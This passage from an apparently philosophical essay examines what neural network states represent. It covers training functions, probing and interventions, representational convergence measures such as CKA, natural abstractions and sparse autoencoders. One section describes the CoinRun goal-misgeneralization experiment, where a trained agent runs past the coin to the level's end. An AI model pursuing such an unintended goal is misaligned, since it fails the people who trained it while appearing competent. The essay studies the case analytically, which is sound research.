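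Iwan Williams uses Shea's idea that feedback can give a system functions to explain why the later training might matter. In the first stage, *pre-training*, the model sees part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next. If people usually complete a certain sentence with a falsehood, the feedback favours the falsehood. A model that has had only this training therefore has the function of continuing text in a likely way, and true answers are at most a side effect.

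In a common kind of later training, people say which of two answers they prefer. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and engineers use its scores to train the model. People tend to mark an answer down *because* it is false or unhelpful, so the connection between words and facts helps explain why the model now answers as it does.

Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. A model keeps answering "Warsaw". This answer is correct if the model's task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw", but wrong if its task is to name the capital.

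However, the people who compare answers reward what they *believe* to be true. If they had missed the news about Kraków, they would have rewarded "Warsaw" too. Perhaps the trained model's function is to give answers that people like these believe, in which case "Warsaw" is a success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people's beliefs about Poland are connected with Poland, so the feedback is too. This is a good reason to think that training connects the model with the world, but it doesn't show whether the model's states are about capitals or about what people take to be capitals. When a computer checks the answers to sums, the feedback doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but the problem of quaddition remains.

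We can also learn little about a model's internal states from the function of the whole model. As Williams points out, a model that is just predicting text might represent the real capitals. When asked to continue the writing of someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct answer and then change it to a wrong one. Another model could predict the text equally well by relying entirely on which words tend to occur together. Both models have the same function and might even give the same outputs.

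### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how training can leave open what a network's states represent. In the game, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to control the character, rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the right-hand end.

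Suppose some internal state guided the agent to its target during training. We could say that the state represented the coin or that it represented the right-hand end, because the coin was at the right-hand end in every training run.

This is like the frog that snaps at both flies and pellets. Millikan would probably say that the state represents the coin, because reaching the end of the level earned a reward only when the coin was there. On this view, the agent that runs past the coin has made a mistake. Neander would look at what the state responded to. If it responded to the end of the level, it represents the end of the level, and the agent has correctly found something its trainers didn't want it to look for.

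Researchers can learn much more about this agent than about a frog's ancestors, because they can move the coin, look at the weights, or retrain the agent with the coin in different places. By moving the coin, they can find out which way the agent will go, but not whether it is wrong to go that way. Similarly, Smith's sums show that he never carries, but not whether he is adding badly.

Natural kinds don't help us choose between the coin and the end of the level, because one is only a patch of colour on a screen and the other is only a place. The case would be different for a robot trained in mines where there was always gold at the east end of the tunnel. Gold is a natural kind and the east end of a tunnel isn't, so a simple preference for natural kinds would imply that the robot's state represents gold. If the robot then rolled past a heap of gold on its way to an empty east end, we would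 have good reason to doubt that the state represents gold. Lewis could agree, since he allowed a bad fit with behaviour to outweigh naturalness, but then behaviour rather than naturalness would determine what the state represents.

### Matching patterns

Perhaps a network's states get their content from how they relate to one another. A rat's brain contains *place cells*, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so the connections among the cells match the layout of the places. According to some models, a rat can use these connections to work out a short route before it moves.

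This is an example of a *structural correspondence*. We can pair internal states with things outside so that the relations among the states preserve the pattern of relations among the things. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. For instance, place cells for neighbouring places needn't be next to each other in the brain, as long as they tend to be active together.

Researchers have found many such patterns in language models. In an early example from 2013, they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and got roughly the vector for "queen". In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that three models produced for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of how colours look to people. The match was modest but statistically significant, although the models had learned only from text. Wes Gurnee and Max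 Tegmark found directions in a model's activation space that followed the order of historical events and the positions of places.

The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that a match of structure is very easy to find. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know the physical world only through its structure. Newman argued that if there are enough things in the world, some relation among them will always have whatever structure we like. So a match of structure is not enough to show that these models represent colours, dates and places.

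Suppose a network has three vectors, and the one for "orange" lies between the ones for "red" and "yellow". This matches the colours, because orange looks intermediate between red and yellow. But we can also define a relation that holds among a teapot, the planet Mars and the number 7, in that order, and among nothing else. Under that relation, the vectors match these three things just as well as they match the colours. We can define such a relation for any three things, so from the match alone we can learn only that the world contains at least three things.

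Natural kinds, or at least natural relations, help here. Like Lewis, we can refuse to count relations that are just arbitrary lists, which excludes the relation among the teapot, Mars and 7 but keeps resemblance between colours. This rules out nearly all of Newman's rivals, but not three stones that weigh one, two and three kilograms, since the middle one really is between the others in weight. We could also pair the vector for "red" with yellow and the vector for "yellow" with red, and orange would still be in the middle. A pattern with hundreds of colours in three dimensions would match far fewer things than a row of three, but this still doesn't explain why the network's states should be about the things they match.

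Williams therefore adds two conditions, which he takes largely from Shea. First, the relations among the internal states must affect what the network does. If neurons happened to vary in colour, their shades might match something in the world, but the brain doesn't respond to those shades. Second, the match must help to explain the system's success. The states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that wouldn't help to explain how the frog catches prey.

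There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" They found that certain layers add a particular vector that changes the model's likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it favoured "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it favoured "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it made the right city more likely without changing the answer. Still, the results suggest that a relation between vectors can affect what the model does.

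The second condition is harder to test because text reflects some of the structure of the world. People write about similar colours in similar ways, so a model could succeed by matching the patterns in how people use colour words, and match the colours themselves only as a by-product. A ban on unnatural relations doesn't rule this out. The fact that two words often occur together is as objective as the fact that two colours look alike, and it is much closer to what the model has encountered.

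Williams suggests an experiment to separate these possibilities. The word "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word patterns more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more. They would have to judge performance by the model's own task. For a model with only pre-training, better predictions of text would count as an improvement, even if more of its answers were false.

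In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment. They changed the vectors that two models produced for city names so that the positions estimated from those vectors moved away from the cities' real positions. The models became much worse at saying which country a city was in. Moving the estimates towards the real positions helped only slightly. This suggests that the models were using something related to geography. But the researchers didn't test the effect of changing patterns of words in the same way, and they scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

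### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding has turned some of these philosophical ideas into criteria that researchers can apply to a network. For a state to represent something, it must carry *information* about that thing, the network must *use* that information, and it must be possible for the state to *misrepresent* the thing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the first two criteria in many theories of content. He thinks the third is more a requirement that any good theory of content should meet than a way of finding out what a state represents.

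Researchers often test for information with a *probe*, a simple program trained to predict something from a network's activation vectors. If a probe can predict from the vectors whether a picture contains a cat, the vectors carry information about cats. Researchers test whether the network uses this information by changing the vectors and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

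Kenneth Li and colleagues combined probing with intervention in an experiment on the board game Othello. They trained a network to play the game, then used probes to read the state of the board from its activity, such as whether there was a black tile on the square e4. When they altered the activity so that the probe's output for e4 changed from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. This is much better evidence that the activity represents the board than the probe's output alone, which might have reflected a correlation that the network never used. The intervention also gives a sense to the idea of error, because the altered network behaves as if the tile were white when it is black.

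But it is an error only if the state represents the tile. In Othello, the sequence of moves determines where every tile is, so there is a black tile on e4 exactly when the moves so far form one of the sequences that leave a black tile there. The state could represent either the tile or this fact about the moves. Both contents carry the same information and support the same moves, so neither a probe nor an intervention could distinguish them. Most of us would prefer the content about the tile because it is simpler, which is a reason of Lewis's kind rather than a result of the experiment.

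Tests can better distinguish between candidate contents when some cases fit one candidate but not the other. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what could make a state represent cats and not cat-shaped things. We could show the network statues of cats, and cats curled up in unusual positions. If the state and the behaviour it produces occur with the curled-up cats but not the statues, "cat-shaped thing" becomes a poor candidate. But Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that one popular technique, which removes information about a chosen property from a network's vectors, can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from another that happens to correlate with it.

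We also need to know what the network is supposed to be doing before we can say that it has used information well. Harding stipulates the task. Iwan Williams wants the training history to determine it, so that the content doesn't depend on what a researcher decides to study. His approach is better suited to explaining how a state could have content of its own, though the coin in CoinRun shows that the training history may not determine the task.

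Many of these difficulties would remain even if we knew everything about the network. Lewis imagined that we had all the physical facts about a man called Karl and had to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers observes that we are close to this position with a neural network, since we can record every weight and activation and test the effects of changing them. He hopes researchers will eventually build a "thought logging" system that would list what a network believes and wants at each moment. They would need a theory for working out these beliefs and desires from the full record of the network, and nobody has a complete one.

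According to Putnam's Twin Earth argument, even a complete record of a network's internal states may not be enough to fix their content. Suppose people on Twin Earth had written the same texts as people on Earth, and engineers there had trained a model in the same way. The two models would have identical weights and give identical results in every test. But if the models' words get their reference from how the people around them use them, "water" refers to H2O in one model's answers and to XYZ in the other's. This difference comes from the kinds in the world, and no probe could find it. Chalmers says that researchers could include facts about the surroundings in their evidence. Where they don't have such facts, he suggests a description, such as "the clear liquid around here", which would be true of both models and would usually explain their behaviour just as well.

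### Kinds without names

The candidates so far have all been contents we can express, such as coins, capitals and cats, but a network might respond to a real pattern for which we have no word. In an example from *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a network huge amounts of data, including medical records, weather reports and traffic. It identifies a factor that seems to be responsible and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, an unnamed one, or a cause that doesn't fit our ideas of a disease, a crime or a change in the weather.

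Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three things that Cappelen and Dever might mean by "alien" content. The network might have predicates that seem as strange to us as "grue". It might combine its representations in ways that have nothing to do with names and predicates, as a machine that invented its own kind of map might. Or its outputs might be neither true nor false, and instead express something like a set of limits on probabilities. Eklund reserves the word "alien" for the last two. A language with a few predicates like "grue" is odd, but we can understand how its sentences work.

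This is a reasonable way to classify languages, but it groups two cases that anyone who believes in natural kinds would consider very different. Grue things have nothing in common that would explain why they behave alike. If the network is right, the factor behind the deaths really does cause them. That factor could be as natural a kind as gold, and our language would be the one missing something.

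The difference matters when a network departs from the categories its trainers gave it. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself after training, until its outputs no longer agree with the original labels. Perhaps it has become better than doctors at detecting cancer. Perhaps "cancer" was a confused category, and the network now follows a division that makes more medical sense. Or perhaps it has drifted, and responds to some feature of the blood that has no medical importance. If there are real kinds of disease, discovering a better category is objectively different from drifting away from any useful one. But that difference doesn't settle whether the outputs still *mean* "cancer" if the network has found a better category. Cappelen and Dever think such questions may have no answer until people decide how to go on using the machines.

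If we can't translate what a network has found, we could look for the nearest idea of our own or learn a new one. Suppose a red light flashes whenever the network detects the factor behind the deaths, and we introduce the word "gloobish" for it. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean the property itself, with the network's response used only to fix which property that is. If the word instead meant "whatever makes the red light flash", we could use it without understanding any more than before. Their proposal works only if the network's response already picks out one property.

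We could follow Putnam's account of "water" by pointing to the patients, the birds and the area of high pressure, and saying that "gloobish" applies to anything of the same kind. This might not tell us which kind, because they could have several things in common, and we would have no established way of talking about them to suggest which one the network had found. When someone points at a tiger, we at least know roughly which of its kinds people usually care about.

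## Whether networks trained on the same world converge on its kinds

If the factor behind the deaths is a real cause, a second network trained on the same records has a good chance of finding it too. If the world has kinds, we would expect good learners to find the same ones, just as Carl Scheele in Sweden and Joseph Priestley in England each discovered oxygen. Realism about kinds therefore leads to a testable prediction that networks with different designs and training should sort things in much the same way.

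Researchers have tested this prediction since 2024 and disagree about the results. If the prediction were right, it would be evidence that the world has kinds. It is a separate question whether it would also tell us what any network's states are about.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that different neural networks are already coming to represent data in more similar ways. They surveyed earlier studies that had found this trend, and compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. Larger networks were more similar in which things they represented as alike. They suggested that all these networks are heading towards "a shared statistical model of reality". The hypothesis's name comes from Plato, who compared us to prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the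 paper's analogy, a photograph and a sentence can both be shadows of the same event.

A statistical model of this sort records which events tend to occur together. Dogs and leads occur together much more often than by chance, while dogs and submarines don't. If photographs and texts both record the same events, a network could learn this pattern from either. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the underlying assumption that a single hidden source generates everything we observe, and that learning works backwards from the observations to the source.

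*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the Platonic explanation. One criticism is that the Platonic argument treats each way of observing the world as a perfect one-to-one record of events. But the caption "A dog on a beach" fits countless photographs, and no photograph shows that the dog's name is Nana. Another criticism is that representations can't converge to reality, because reality isn't a representation. This seems easier to answer, since maps can become more accurate without the country being a map.

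Even a perfect record of which things occur together would not identify kinds. Dogs occur with tails because of how dogs develop, and with leads because of how people keep them. The record would include both patterns, but it would not show that only the first reflects the nature of dogs.

### How to compare two networks

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and compare the relations among one network's activation vectors with the relations among the other's. They can't compare the vectors directly, because one network may have 768 units in a layer and the other 4,096, and unit 12 in one has no special connection with unit 12 in the other.

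One method uses a *kernel*, a table of how similar a network's vectors are for each pair of inputs. Suppose one network gives a similarity of 0.9 for a dog and a wolf, 0.2 for a dog and a car, and 0.1 for a wolf and a car. Another gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same pairs. The numbers differ, but the pattern is much the same. A popular score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures how well two such tables match after adjusting each for its average values. It is 1 when the patterns are identical and supposed to be close to 0 when they are unrelated.

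Another method looks only at near neighbours. For each input, we list the k inputs whose vectors are closest to it in one network, do the same for the other network, and count how many inputs are on both lists:

overlap = average, over all inputs, of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

To compare a picture network with a text network, researchers use photographs with captions. They find the k photographs nearest to a photograph of a dog in the picture network's representations, and the k captions nearest to its caption in the text network's. If k is 10 and three of the captions belong to photographs in the first group, the overlap for that photograph and its caption is 0.3.

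CKA is a *global* measure because every pair of inputs affects it, including pairs that are far apart, while neighbour overlap is *local*. Both avoid the crudest version of Newman's objection because researchers choose the relation before they look for a match, but two networks can still match by luck.

### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. One reason is their *width*, the number of units in a layer.

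Suppose the units of two networks produce unrelated random numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Take one unit from each network and calculate their covariance, which measures how far their outputs rise and fall together, over n inputs. The true covariance is 0, but in a finite sample it will usually come out a little above or below. The square of this error is 1/(n − 1) on average. If one layer has d_x units and the other has d_y, there are d_x × d_y ways to pair a unit from one with a unit from the other, so the squares add up, on average, to

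d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs, this total is about 1,025 when each layer has 1,024 units and about 16,400 when each has 4,096. CKA divides a similar total by terms for how similar each network is to itself, but those terms grow too slowly to cancel the increase. For two unrelated layers of equal width d, CKA is roughly d/n as long as d is much smaller than n, so two unrelated layers of 100 units score about 0.1 on 1,000 inputs. In simulations with wider layers, Gröger and colleagues got scores close to 0.8 from random numbers.

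Neighbour overlap hardly suffers from this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of the k neighbours on one list has a k in n − 1 chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is

k / (n − 1)

For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is 10/1,023, or just under 1 per cent, however wide the networks are.

The other source of chance similarity is *depth*, the number of layers. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of one network to compare with which layer of another, so they usually try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and networks with 24 and 40 layers have 960. The best of 960 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144, even if the networks have nothing in common beyond chance.

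Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the photographs in order but assign the captions to them at random, which destroys any real connection, and calculate the score again. After doing this a few hundred times, they find the threshold that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

(observed score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

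or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, an observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. To correct for depth, they repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers after each shuffle, using the same shuffled order for every layer.

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison, using 1,024 captioned images from the WIT dataset and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models came from five families, including CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and how capable the language model was. If more capable models are converging, this correlation should be high.

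| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global trend largely disappeared, while the local one hardly changed. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the photographs with videos, though only with the larger video models.

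These numbers show whether similarity grows as models improve, not how similar the models are. All 204 pairs were more alike than chance by both measures, so even on this evidence vision and language models share some global structure. Gröger and colleagues deny only that better models share more of it. A correlation of 0.45 is also not negligible, though it is much weaker than 0.86.

The local agreement is also limited. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that is sensitive only to the exact distances between very close points, its calibrated score fell to about zero. The networks matched in which photographs were nearest to a given photograph but not in how near they were.

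Gröger and colleagues conclude that neural networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships, meaning which inputs are near which. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* because Aristotle was Plato's student and discussed relations in his *Categories*. The name has nothing to do with natural kinds, and two networks could have the same neighbours for every input in a world without any kinds. For example, if a thousand pebbles varied smoothly in weight, two networks could have the same ten nearest neighbours for each pebble, even though no boundary divided the pebbles into kinds.

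### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that researchers disagree about convergence largely because they test for different things. Some tests are stronger than others. If two networks give the same distances between all their inputs, they must also give the same order of distances, and therefore the same nearest neighbours for every input. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one network puts a wolf, a cat and a car at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a dog, while another puts them at 1, 4 and 9. The dog's neighbours are in the same order in both networks, but their distances from the dog differ.

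Shi and colleagues arrange these tests in a *lattice*, in which some tests imply others and some are independent. They say Huh and colleagues claimed agreement at the top of the lattice, where networks share all their distances, but based this on evidence of neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

Shi and colleagues don't think Gröger and colleagues have shown that global convergence fails, either. Their explanation for the low calibrated scores is that chance gives some layers much higher CKA scores than others. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.5 when chance alone would give 0.1, and another pair scores 0.45 when chance alone would give 0.4. The best observed score is 0.5, from the first pair, but the best score after shuffling the captions is about 0.4, from the second pair. Calibration therefore reduces 0.5 to about 0.17, whereas calibrating the first pair by itself would give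 0.44.

To see how much this matters, Shi and colleagues measured whether similarity to vision models increased with size in four families of language models. Their scale ran from 1 (every larger model is more similar) to −1 (every larger model is less similar).

| Language models | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
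| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration therefore removed the trend in some families and not in others. When the researchers chose a layer in advance, either a middle one or the last, the calibrated trend had the same direction as the original in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, but some of their evidence is weak. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. They also expected calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair to preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but it didn't.

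The local result may also depend on how the vectors are rescaled. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling them differently reversed both trends for a middle layer of the BLOOMZ models. The CKA trend went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that it falls sharply on large collections if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. They concluded that the structure the networks share is coarse. Shi and colleagues also found that, with k at ten, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. They point out that the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer together than the ten nearest of 256, so the test is stricter. When k grew in proportion to the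 number of images, the overlap was fairly stable. Even with k fixed at ten, the chance level falls too, from about 0.039 to about 0.0006, so the overlap rises from about 2.3 times chance to about 14 times.

If networks group dogs together but differ in which dogs they place closest to each other, a realist about kinds might argue that the kind is real and the finer distinctions depend on the network. But measures of overlap don't show where the coarse divisions lie. The hundred nearest neighbours of a spaniel could be other spaniels, dogs of all breeds, or animals on beaches.

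Low CKA scores can also mislead. Many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units, which they call *superposition*. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA then depends on both which features a network represents and how it packs them into its units. If two networks compress the same 1,000 features into 100 units in unrelated ways, their CKA score will be only about 0.1. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more.

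Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found that networks identical except for their random starting weights packed features into their units differently. They trained small networks on 64 artificial features, then trained another network to separate the features. For networks of 16 and 32 units, the separated features matched much better than the original units. For networks of 8 units, they matched less well, perhaps because those networks had kept fewer features in common. Two networks could therefore learn the same kinds and still score badly when their units are compared.

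### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The measures so far compare networks only with each other, whereas the AI safety researcher John Wentworth starts from the world. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth 2021), he suggests that most of the general concepts people use correspond to something physical. He argues that only a small amount of information about most systems matters to anything far away. The individual movements of the gas molecules in a balloon, for example, make almost no difference to someone across the room. Temperature, pressure and a few other quantities usually capture what matters at that distance. He hypothesizes that such summaries are the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones.

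If this is right, we should be able to find our concepts in networks designed very differently from our brains, and to work out from the physics of an environment which concepts a learner will acquire there. Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would measure the abstractions in an environment. Researchers could then check, without relying on human categories, whether a network's categories match the world's.

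*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's project, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what abstractions are. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) develop that account further in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's, meaning that its value can be calculated from the other's.

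Wentworth and Lorell prove that two conditions guarantee a translation between agents' latent variables. Suppose we toss a bent coin 100,000 times. The first 50,000 tosses help us predict the rest only because they are evidence of the coin's bias, so once we know the bias, they don't help any further. We can also estimate the bias very well from either half alone. A latent that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is a *natural latent*. Another agent may never have thought of the coin as biased, but if its model accounts for the connection between the two halves, we can calculate the bias from its latent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no more general conditions would guarantee a translation without further assumptions.

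This result is attractive to someone who believes in natural kinds because it gives a reason why learners should share some concepts, without assuming that they have similar brains or that anyone taught them the same words. It also resembles Ryder's idea that a brain cell becomes tuned to whatever explains why beaks go with feathers.

But the theorem applies to a particular set of observations, divided into particular parts. If the observations are of many spaniels, being a spaniel might account for what they have in common. If they are of many breeds, being a dog might do so, and if they include wolves and foxes, being a canid might. Each of these could be a natural latent for its own set of observations. We would then need to say which set matters for a given state, just as defenders of the sample theory had to say which kind a speaker was naming.

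A reader of Wentworth's post made a related objection, distinguishing the claim that *useful* abstractions exist from the claim that each phenomenon has a *unique* natural one. The reader thought that competing schools of scientists seem to count against uniqueness. A defender could reply that some schools are just mistaken, but that won't cover every case, because Dupré's fishermen and zoologists both make good predictions about whales.

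Wentworth and Lorell believe there is already "ample empirical evidence" that humans and AI systems converge on the same concepts. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares networks that learn to predict the same environment and provides some experimental evidence that they develop a shared structure, though a network's architecture limits how much they share.

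Shi and colleagues also describe two studies of networks that predict how atoms interact. Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared whole structures and found strong agreement between different networks. Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh compared single atoms in crystals and found almost no overlap between the atoms that different networks represent as similar. The chemical elements are the best examples of natural kinds we have, but these networks are not an ideal place to look for them, because engineers normally give the networks each atom's element as input. The networks therefore don't have to discover the elements.

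### Could agreement settle what a state is about?

Landau and Keren argue that even if future experiments showed that all good networks converge by every measure, the disjunction problem would remain unsolved. Measures of alignment show that two networks organise their inputs in similar ways, but not why a state represents one thing rather than another, or which of its responses are errors.

An exact copy of a network will match the original perfectly on every measure of similarity. But if it was unclear whether a state in the original meant "dog" or "dog or fox in fog", it is equally unclear in the copy. Two networks trained separately could also treat a fox in fog just as they treat a dog, and their agreement wouldn't show whether they had both made a mistake.

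Landau and Keren suggest that the results of Gröger and colleagues illustrate the disjunction problem in practice, because larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. But accidental correlation and the disjunction problem seem to be separate problems. Calibration can remove similarity that is due to chance, but the fox sets off the state because it looks like a dog, and calibration wouldn't change that.

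Landau and Keren are more convincing about what convergence shows. Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the world's structure. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence also fits a much weaker claim, that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. Several things besides natural kinds could produce such structures.

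The most obvious alternative explanation for convergence is shared data. People chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. A dog is usually in the middle of the picture and has a word of its own. Networks might agree about dogs because people pay attention to dogs. They might agree about weeds for the same reason, though weeds are not a natural kind.

Human labels could have a similar effect, since many vision models learn to sort pictures into categories that people have chosen. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because Gröger and colleagues found the same local trend for DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions.

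Networks might also agree because engineers train them in similar ways. Shi and colleagues tested this with very simple networks that learned to compress and reconstruct data. When training included a penalty for large weights, separately trained networks reliably agreed about neighbours and distances, provided they had at least 4,096 examples. Without the penalty, none of 48 pairs agreed by those standards at any finite sample size tested. The data source and task were the same, so the penalty produced the agreement. The penalty may matter less in practice, since larger networks that the researchers trained on pictures agreed about neighbours without it.

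### The realist's reply

The best reply to these rival explanations is that some of them are compatible with an explanation by kinds. People have a word for dogs partly because dogs are alike in many ways that matter, and captions about dogs are similar for the same reason. If a network learns about dogs from captions, the kind may still explain what it learned, just as a pupil can learn about gold from a teacher who learned about it from samples. Labels that ignored the structure of the world, such as "grue", would be much less useful for predicting anything new. So even if networks converge because of our data, real similarities among things will often be part of why the data has the structure it has.

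This is a good reply, and it would also explain why networks rarely group dogs with cherries, which suggests that real similarities limit what a network is likely to learn. But it applies just as well to regularities that people have produced, such as the association between dogs and leads.

A realist could also concede that convergence doesn't fix content by itself, and say that kinds supply the candidates while a state's causes and its role in the network decide among them. Landau and Keren would probably be sympathetic, since they recommend finding out what a network's states do and which other parts of the network use them. But then the causes and the role select the content, as they did for Ryder's brain cell, and they can't decide between "dog" and "canid" if the network has seen no canids except dogs. Convergence with other networks trained on the same pictures doesn't settle the choice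 either.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

We can't easily test these explanations on internet photographs, because kinds, labels and human attention all tend to coincide there. Researchers could separate these three in an artificial world where they decide what the kinds are.

Suppose researchers simulate creatures of two hidden types. A creature's type determines how it grows, which affects its shape, movements and diet. Half the creatures of each type have stripes, so stripes are independent of type. The researchers give some networks labels for type, others labels for stripes, and others no labels. In one set of pictures, creatures of the first type usually stand on grass and those of the second on sand, and in another set this is reversed. The researchers also vary the design of the networks, the task and the penalty on large weights.

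If kinds drive convergence, networks with different labels, settings and training should still group the creatures by type. If labels drive it, networks given stripe labels should group the creatures by stripes and agree with one another more than with the rest. If the choice of pictures drives it, networks should group the creatures by whether they appear on grass or sand. If engineering habits drive it, agreement should depend mainly on whether two networks had the same task and penalty.

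The experiment would also need a second world as a control, in which the creatures vary smoothly and have no hidden types. If networks agree as much there, their agreement in the first world isn't evidence of kinds. Given the disputes about measurement, the researchers would have to choose the layers in advance, calibrate the scores and try several sizes of neighbourhood. They should also check which creatures each network groups together, since a high score doesn't show what the groups are.

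If the realist's prediction succeeded and every network grouped the creatures by type, we would know that the type explains why the networks agree. But all the creatures of the first type also share a shape, a way of moving and a diet, so a state that responds to them could represent the type or just these traits. If the researchers showed the networks a creature of the second type that had grown up to look and behave exactly like the first, every network would presumably treat it as the first type. This would be a mistake if the state represents the type, but not if it represents the traits, and the networks' agreement would not show which it represents.

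## Whether a network's states divide into determinate features

Before we can say whether a state represents a type of creature or only its traits, we have to decide what counts as a representational vehicle. The vehicle might be a layer's whole activation vector, a single unit, or a direction in activation space.

Engineers usually talk about "features". Williams and colleagues point out that engineers use this word both for things inside a network, such as a direction in activation space, and for things outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It is safer to use the word only for the thing inside and ask separately what it represents. Many researchers hope that each network has one true set of features, and some talk of "carving neural networks at their joints", which applies the realist view of natural kinds to a network's internal states.

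### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Single units are poor candidates for features, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on the first network's activation vectors. Its *encoder* turns each vector x into a long list of numbers f(x), one for each feature, and nearly all of them are zero. Its *decoder* has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's number and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. In symbols:

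f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b, while σ sets weak responses to zero. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the quantity that training tries to make small, apart from an extra term in some versions, as:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first part is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the vector and its approximation. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, where S is often the sum of the numbers in f(x) and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero. Without a limit of either kind, the autoencoder could copy the vector.

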